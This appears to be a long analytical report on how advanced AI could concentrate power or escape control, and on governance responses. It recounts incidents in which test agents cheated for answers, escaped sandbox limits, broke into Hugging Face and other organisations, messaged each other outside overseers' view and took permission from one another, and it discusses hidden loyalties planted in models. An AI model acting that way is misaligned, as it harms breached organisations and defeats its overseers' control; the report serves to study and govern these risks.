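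Physical limits do little to stop a president who replaces officials with software, but they make it harder to build an army in secret. AI can design a drone in minutes, but someone still has to obtain the metal, build the factory and test the result. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 after companies scale up production. Production on that scale would take a large industry, which would be hard to hide. Forethought replies that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the force could be small. However, those battalions usually won because other soldiers thought the rest of the army supported them, and an unknown private force would find it harder to give that impression. Building an army in secret is therefore the least convincing of the routes.

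Existing armed forces would also make a coup harder. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, and this kind of shared expectation makes coups fail. Armies are also cautious about autonomous weapons. This protection should last as long as humans make up most of the forces that can act quickly. It would weaken before full automation, because a small automated force could be enough for a coup if the human soldiers hesitated.

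The most promising answer is to train AI to obey the law instead of a leader. Copies of a model tend to act alike, so one well-trained model could be more reliable than an army of people who might go along with those around them. But some dangerous steps may be legal. Davidson points out that current American law might allow military robots to be programmed to follow the president's instructions. An AI that does engineering work and refuses only illegal requests might also agree to build a secret loyalty into another model, if no law prohibits it.

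In a constitutional crisis, the two sides disagree about what the law is, and someone has to decide how the AI should interpret it. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules intended, those people gain enormous power, especially if they had intentions they never wrote down. If it follows a court or committee, that body could declare itself the government and the machines would enforce this, whereas people would ignore a supreme court that did the same. If the AI relies on its own reading of the text, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously.

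Forethought recommends testing models on very many such cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on them. Further training can make even a model that passes stop following the law, so its behaviour still depends on who holds the weights and whether anyone else must approve changes.

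## Could the small group lose control too?

Most routes to concentrated power depend on AI systems behaving as the people who train and instruct them want. In 2026 the two leading developers repeatedly failed to get the behaviour they wanted. Their agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and in the worst case OpenAI took more than two months to understand what was happening. A small group could also lose control because competition pushes it to move faster than it wants, or because everyone, including leaders, gradually loses influence. The last possibility is the most speculative, and it seems more likely to leave a few people in charge than nobody.

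### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had tried to keep them off the internet, but they got online anyway. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and no human directed it.

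The agents were looking for test answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they thought the scoring program would check their method too. It didn't, so the break-in added nothing to their scores. A Hugging Face employee who investigated told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

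OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. On 12 May one of them left a message for others on an internal system, and more followed. A team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the breach followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, led OpenAI to connect the attack to its own agents the next day.

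METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. So their review leaves out the weeks when the warning signs appeared, and the final week, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI partly blames training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The models also rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

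The tests also lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In later experiments, ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs.

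### Other agents that exceeded their limits

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September. A misconfigured evaluation can explain how a model reached a real organisation, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell that the organisation was real.

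OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, with new safety requirements. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run again got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and reported the incident within days, much faster than in July, but the new requirements had not prevented another escape.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This time the company found the problem before any customer had the model.

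### What the owners still controlled

In all these cases the developers could still switch their systems off, which is of little use to people who don't know they need to. For a time, they lost the power to set the systems' aims. Earlier experiments had shown that tuning can have unintended side effects. In the July breach, the same thing happened inside a leading company, with real victims.

The successful shutdowns are weak evidence that owners could stop a system that resisted. The agents were trying to get test answers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they tried to stay running. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a system trying to avoid shutdown could have used that access. OpenAI could also quarantine the model because nobody else had the weights. The company expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities soon, and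 nobody could recall every copy of those.

On the other hand, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests, so the breach exaggerates the risk from the products customers use. But making agents safer doesn't guarantee fewer incidents if their number grows. Suppose each agent has one chance in 1,000 of escaping its limits. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Making each agent a hundred times safer lowers this to about 1%, but running a hundred times as many agents raises it back to about 70%. One escape may be enough, because agents can share what they find.

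Anyone who wants to use AI to seize power also faces this problem. They would train loyalty into a model using much the same training methods that led OpenAI's agents to cheat, with fewer people to check the result.

### Slowing down alone

A developer that sees a warning can pause, but its rivals may carry on. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by 12 September, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

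Anthropic went further on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company had delayed the first training run of its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continue, and Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. Altman and Brockman want common safety rules for a similar reason. They think careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones.

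How much a company loses by pausing depends on how long it pauses. Since 2024 the leading model has typically kept first place for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could take away most of a company's time in the lead. The loss in capability would be much smaller, because the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, or 1.6 points in six weeks. If the company paused for a year while its rivals kept going, it would fall 14 points behind. The best open-weight models were recently only 8 points behind, so the company would be selling a model worse than ones available for free.

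Competition therefore still leaves room for short pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day this pause was announced, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article. But a joint slowdown could count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down.

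Some critics doubt the developers' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, points out that each new model costs more than the last, so a slower race would also help the developers' finances. These are good reasons to give more weight to a developer's actions, such as delaying a training run, than to its essays. But the competitive pressure could still be real, because a company that profits from a joint slowdown can lose by slowing down alone.

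In this second kind of failure, the makers may still control each of their systems, but they can't control how fast development moves. A chief executive who thinks the race is too dangerous can leave it but can't stop the others from continuing.

### How everyone could lose influence

A third kind of failure needs neither a disobedient system nor a plot. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named it "gradual disempowerment" in 2025, to distinguish it from a sudden loss of control, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains. Their argument has five premises:

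1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, own things and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and cooperation.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role, including making decisions, producing art and keeping others company.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use the substitute, even if their leaders have doubts.
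4. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, and they have fewer ways to correct it.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that earns its money without workers, for instance, can spend some of it on weakening the laws that protect them.

If all five are true, people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved only step by step and no system ever sought power. Oil-rich states are less accountable to their citizens, which gives the first premise some support. The premise also applies to culture. A set of beliefs that made its followers starve or stop working used to die out with them, but it could survive if machines did the work.

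*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the argument also assumes AI will keep progressing without interruption while people's influence declines. But new models need chip factories, power stations and customers. Mass unemployment might cause enough unrest to halt construction, which would stop the process partway, though conditions by then might be very bad.

### Owners, voters and AI advisers

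*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes the most useful objections. The first is that people will still own things. Suppose an economy pays 60 in wages and 40 to the owners of capital, and AI then takes over all the work and triples output to 300. If AI systems own nothing, the whole 300 goes to human owners. Humanity is richer, but people who lived only on wages have no income. A 20% tax would raise 60, enough to replace every lost wage. But the people in power would need a reason to collect the tax and share it out.

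The notes also argue that leaders would keep their formal powers. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what the people it works for want, these leaders could ask it for honest warnings about where things are heading. They would also have strong reasons to cooperate, and they would have time because the change would be gradual. One guess in the notes is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

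This argument is persuasive about presidents and chief executives, but less so about ordinary voters and shareholders. Votes matter because officials, courts and soldiers act on the result, and shares matter because courts enforce shareholders' rights. If a few people control the machines that do those jobs, everyone else's legal rights depend on those few people. Honest advice may not be enough either, since developers already say publicly that the race is dangerous and are still taking part in it.

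Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. AIs that do what their owners want can help companies compete with each other, even as that competition leads to an outcome none of the companies chose. An AI that looks after everyone's long-term interests would resist this, but it is much harder to build, and a company might not want to sell it.

The notes also contain an attempt at the strongest case for the opposing view. In it, about 20 frontier developers compete across several power blocs, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, and people who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Different growth rates could cause this. If careful owners earn 5% a year and owners who let AI run everything earn 10%, the careful owners' share of all wealth falls from half to about a fifth in 30 years. Whether people have then lost power depends on whether the unsupervised systems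 still act for their owners.

People could also hand over authority on purpose. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will safely pass authority to superintelligent systems, a view Amodei rejects. According to the notes, a handover could be good if the systems were aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent. But a mistaken handover would be hard to reverse, and developers cannot yet vouch for a system's motives. A team at OpenAI noticed some of its agents' messages within about two weeks, but the company took more than two months to uncover the full extent of what the agents were doing.

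### Which failures need general AI?

Narrow systems can pursue the wrong thing. OpenAI described a game-playing program from about ten years ago that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing a boat race. That did no harm outside the game. A narrow hacking or trading system could do real damage, but it would need a much broader understanding of people to hide its aims from its owners or talk them out of shutting it down.

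Competition doesn't require general AI either. Armies can feel forced to automate air defence because their enemies have, and social media companies can feel forced to copy a rival's addictive feed. The pressure is stronger with general AI because a lead in AI research might grow by itself.

Gradual disempowerment can begin with narrow tools. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as an unintended result of many systems acting together, and lists the competence of those systems as variable. But the people who do essential jobs can bargain as long as those jobs still need them, so everyone loses that leverage only when AI can do nearly all jobs. A collection of specialised services could do those jobs as well as a single general system could.

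### How concentration and loss of control feed each other

A small group could concentrate power first and then lose control of its AI. The staff who might refuse a leader's order are often the same people who would notice a misbehaving machine. At OpenAI, a human team saw warning signs in May, although the information didn't reach the right leaders. If agents had replaced that team, there might have been no warning. The July agents sometimes accepted one another's word as permission. A ruler who has automated the whole government could therefore face no human opposition and still not know what the machines are doing.

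Loss of control can also lead to concentration. After the breach, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and restricted access to model weights. Both steps are sensible, but they mean fewer people can examine the next model. A government would take this much further if it reacted to a worse accident by putting all advanced AI into one secure project.

Three AI developers can agree to slow down more easily than 20 can, which makes runaway competition less likely. But with only three, one of them or the government above them could more easily take control of everything.

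## What should be governed when nobody knows which outcome is coming?

A government that limits advanced AI to a few organisations makes it harder for terrorists to misuse, but easier for someone inside those organisations to take control. The right balance depends partly on whether AI becomes general, and even more on how much harm concentrated control would do. Some measures, such as independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, are worth having either way, and by December 2026 a few were law in some places. But most existing rules deal with accidents and attacks, and very few limit what a head of state could do with AI.

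### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting AI. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, with people still in charge. Even a general system could be "normal" in this sense if companies adopted it slowly and kept control of it. They think the main dangers come from people who use AI for their own ends, for example to attack a hospital's computers or weaken a democracy.

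One recommendation is resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. For example, governments can pay people who find and report software flaws, and can require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers' orders. These steps help whether or not an attacker used AI.

They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the employees of a few companies would have enough access to study how safe the models were.

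Their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can control the spread of bombs because bombs need enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI. They think restrictions would delay its spread by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to license each release and forbid open weights.

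Advanced chips are more of a bottleneck than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, since OpenAI needed over 100,000 of them to train Astra. But this bottleneck can't stop last year's abilities from becoming cheap, so restriction probably delays the spread of AI more than it prevents it. Even a few months' delay can be valuable. OpenAI reported hundreds of serious flaws to Linux's maintainers while few outsiders had the model that found them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that giving defenders a head start like this could help.

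Narayanan and Kapoor are least convincing when they assume that defenders will keep up. They point out that fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until it crashes, have found flaws faster than people for years, and that anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. But a fuzzer can't go on to break into a company by itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If AI carries out the whole attack, a hospital without security staff may have no time to respond. They agree that hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the US government is bad at the patient work across many agencies that resilience requires.

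*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the premise that AI is a normal technology. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that later ones will resemble the effects of earlier technologies. The reply still accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from that premise may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology can't risk slowing its own defences.

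### Deterrence, one project or open weights

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) made a very different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They expect AI that could let one country dominate the rest. They want to deter every country from building it with the threat that a rival could plant saboteurs, hack the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, and they would combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

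Deterrence works only if the rival notices the project in time and can stop it without starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if data centres became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, with a risk of nuclear escalation. The project may be just as hard to notice, because an existing data centre might look the same from outside if AI research accelerated inside it. Even successful deterrence between countries wouldn't limit the power of a president or chief executive at home.

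In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium of countries that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race to build it and leave only one set of weights to protect. But the member countries would need to keep control of the people running the project.

Forethought explains why this would be hard. Outsiders would lack the tools to check a single project's models for hidden loyalties. Without competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best models. Any hidden loyalty or security flaw in its models would reach every army and government office that used them.

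The opposite proposal is to publish the weights of powerful models. Mark Zuckerberg argued for this in 2024, when Meta was giving away its Llama models. He thought that if everyone had similar AI, large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off smaller bad actors. That might work against hackers or spammers, but it seems much less likely to work against a new virus, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Nobody can withdraw published weights if the policy turns out to be a mistake. Most people would also still have to rent chips to run the models.

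### Rules against coups

Forethought accepts some limits on access but wants no single person or group to benefit from them. It would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or plant a hidden loyalty in another model. Armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no one person would command enough military AI to carry out a coup.

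It would also set different limits on different capabilities. Anyone could use AI for political strategy unless that proved dangerous, because such AI helps a plotter most when opponents don't have it. Hacking models would go first to the people who protect important systems. Only a few people could use AI to design weapons, and several government bodies would supervise them. A developer's employees and auditors would have access to its best AI for research, so that an executive couldn't use it to hide something from them.

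Forethought argues that these protections would prevent some attempts to seize power even if a determined leader could remove them, because many people seize power only when they see an easy chance. It also thinks that leaders who don't know who will end up with the advantage have a reason to support rules that bind them all.

Forethought puts particular hope in contracts, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is strong evidence against relying on contracts, since the government turned to other suppliers. Contracts would offer much better protection if every major supplier insisted on the same terms, or if a law required them.

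### Spread against concentration

These proposals conflict because limiting who has powerful AI reduces misuse by outsiders but gives more power to those who have it. Suppose a government can either restrict powerful AI to a few approved organisations or let it spread. The figures below are invented, and a higher number means more harm.

| Policy | Harm if AI stays narrow | Harm if AI becomes general |
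|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 4 | 2 |
| Spread | 1 | 6 |

If AI stays narrow, restriction mostly leaves customers with higher prices and less choice. If AI becomes general, spreading it lets anyone use it for an attack. Let p be the probability that AI becomes general. The expected harms are:

restrict: 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p

spread: 1(1 − p) + 6p = 1 + 5p

They are equal when p is 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, restricting does less harm.

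But the harm of 2 depends on the few approved organisations behaving well. If one of them might use general AI to take over the country, the harm from restricting could be 8 if general AI arrives. The expected harm from restricting is then 4 + 4p, higher than 1 + 5p at every probability. Even if general AI were certain, the harm would be 8 from restricting and 6 from spreading.

More generally, if restriction does harm x when AI becomes general, restricting is better only when p is above 3/(9 − x). That threshold is 60% if x is 4 and 75% if x is 5. If x is 6 or more, restricting is never better. Two people can agree that general AI is 70% likely and still choose opposite policies because one puts x at 4 and the other at 5. To settle their argument, they would need to agree on how likely the people in charge are to abuse their position and on who could stop them, rather than get better forecasts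 of general AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI has no similar set of past events, and experts' estimates of catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or more. They also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

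A government can compare policies without a forecast by asking how much worse each might be than the best choice for the outcome that occurs. Using the figures in the table, restricting could be up to 3 worse than the best choice, and spreading up to 4 worse. Suppose the government could also share powerful AI with several independent organisations that watch one another, with a harm of 2 if AI stays narrow and 4 if it becomes general. Sharing would then be at most 2 worse than the best choice, so a government that wants to avoid a large mistake should share. This choice no longer depends on p, though the harms are still guesses.

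Real policies may offer a compromise between the risk of a coup and the risk of terrorism. Forethought argues that giving a dangerous capability to several trusted organisations instead of one greatly reduces the risk of a coup. If those organisations are careful, the extra risk from terrorists should be small.

### Measures that suit one outcome

If AI stays narrow, the main causes of concentration are cost and convenience, which competition law can address. A court can stop a company from paying phone makers to install its assistant as the default. A regulator can require interoperability, so that products from different companies have to work together. Customers could then move an assistant's notes about them to a competitor, making it much easier to switch.

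These measures do less against a general AI that could replace soldiers and officials, because an army that can choose among five suppliers can still obey one president. Competition could also increase the danger by pushing developers to move faster than they think is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition and open models, which help if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

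Limits on automated armed force matter most if AI becomes general. A law could require several senior officers to approve any order to a large robot force and let a judge veto it, or it could cap the share of a country's forces that can act without human soldiers. While AI stays narrow, such a law would add less protection, because people still do most of an army's work and can refuse orders. But it would probably be easier to pass then, before military commanders have robot forces they don't want to give up.

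### Measures that suit both

Publishing specifications and system prompts is useful for any system that takes written instructions, however narrow it is. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users, and an overwhelming majority wanted to know what system prompts contained. They also describe what outsiders have learned from published prompts. Within months, Anthropic went from allowing Claude to write some sexual or violent fiction to forbidding graphic versions of it. xAI's public record lists edits to Grok's prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. In the last edit, xAI told Grok to form its own views instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

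But a company could publish one prompt and use another. A reader raised this on the AI Futures Project's blog and pointed out that asking the model wouldn't help, because the secret prompt could include an instruction to recite the public one. An auditor with access to the company's servers could compare the digital fingerprints of the published prompt and the one in use. A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprints match, the prompts are the same.

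Forethought proposes the same check for weights. The developer would take a model's fingerprint immediately after training and store it in several safe places, so that others could later confirm that nobody had altered the model. But a fingerprint can't show that the model was harmless when training ended. To judge that, auditors need to see the model's internal workings, training data and code, since audits of answers alone have missed most of the hidden loyalties that researchers planted.

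xAI never named the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. A protected log of who changed a model, and on whose orders, would help a court identify the people responsible and might discourage such changes. Developers can also divide authority by having separate teams handle each stage of training and requiring several people to approve a change. If three reviewers decide independently and each has a 10% chance of letting a bad change through, it gets past all three one time in a thousand. If all three do what the same chief executive says, they add no protection, so some of them need to answer to an independent board or an outside body.

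Whistleblower protection helps people who discover a secret order report it without losing their jobs, but only while people are still doing the work. Forethought suggests that once AI has replaced most of the staff, AI systems could alert outside organisations when someone asks them to help with a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of letting AI systems make safety decisions on their own, because this gives more power to the systems and to whoever trained them. A reasonable compromise is to let AI systems send alerts but have people make every decision about what to do next.

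These measures would also make restriction less dangerous. In the worked example, spreading AI was always better when restriction did harm of 8 if AI turned out to be general. If audits and divided authority cut that harm to 3, restricting would be better whenever general AI was more than 50% likely. People who disagree about how widely to share AI therefore have a common reason to support these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor report that both camps support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but say the federal government has taken no concrete action on them.

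### What exists in December 2026

The table shows which of the four powers over an AI system each measure affects: its aims, access to it, its uses, and switching it off or changing it.

| Measure | Status | Powers it affects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Access, and switching off or changing | Leaves out systems used only for military or national security purposes |
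| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | None directly, but requires disclosure | Sets no standard a model must meet |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None directly, but requires disclosure | Same |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | In force since January 2026 | Uses | Covers only employers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Aims, and switching off or changing | No penalties |
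| US controls on chip exports | In force | Access | Published weights, and chips rented abroad |
| US–China talks | Under way | None yet | No binding duties |
| Developers' own commitments | Voluntary | Aims, and switching off or changing | The company can drop them |

The European law is the strongest of these. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

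California requires large developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and protect certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Its law defines a catastrophe mainly by deaths and damage, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so a model that secretly favoured one politician wouldn't normally count. New York's law is similar. The Illinois law is equally useful for narrow and general systems because it governs how employers use AI. It forbids discriminatory uses and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring.

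The US government has mostly relied on AI companies to govern themselves. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that an executive order accompanied the accord and that the vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them.

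On 3 December officials and the companies set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, as they did in July. They could prevent another Hugging Face breach, but the published milestones don't address an executive who orders a hidden loyalty built into a model. Because each company hires its own auditor, it could also choose a lenient one.

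The task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says Trump created the task force to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in superintelligence. That goal could conflict with the task force's safety work if a safety problem calls for a delay. The same report says Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI safety measures are needed. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could help prevent the kind of misunderstanding that deterrence by sabotage might cause, but it gives neither country a say over the other's models.

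Export controls show how hard it is to limit the spread of AI even when a government wants to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the model involved. Until a new rule in November, Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

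In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want shared limits on superintelligence. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own progress. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is hard to improve without a better model, but it doesn't measure abilities that come from the software around the model, such as the harness that raised Astra's score on unfamiliar games.

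### Bills that would let the government block models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though the version Lau and colleagues describe adds audits of AI systems that help build new ones.

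The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would give outsiders a view of models that only insiders can use. The Act would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, that would be autumn 2028, the year after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

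None of the three is law, and passing one will be difficult. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will be short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

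The bills also raise a new form of the conflict between spread and concentration. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The president appoints and can dismiss the secretary, so a president might have a release blocked to punish a developer that refused to drop its limits on military use. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring published reasons for every decision, a quick appeal to a court, and reports to members of both parties. These requirements would make it much harder for a president to stop a model because its developer had refused an order, while still letting the president stop a dangerous one.
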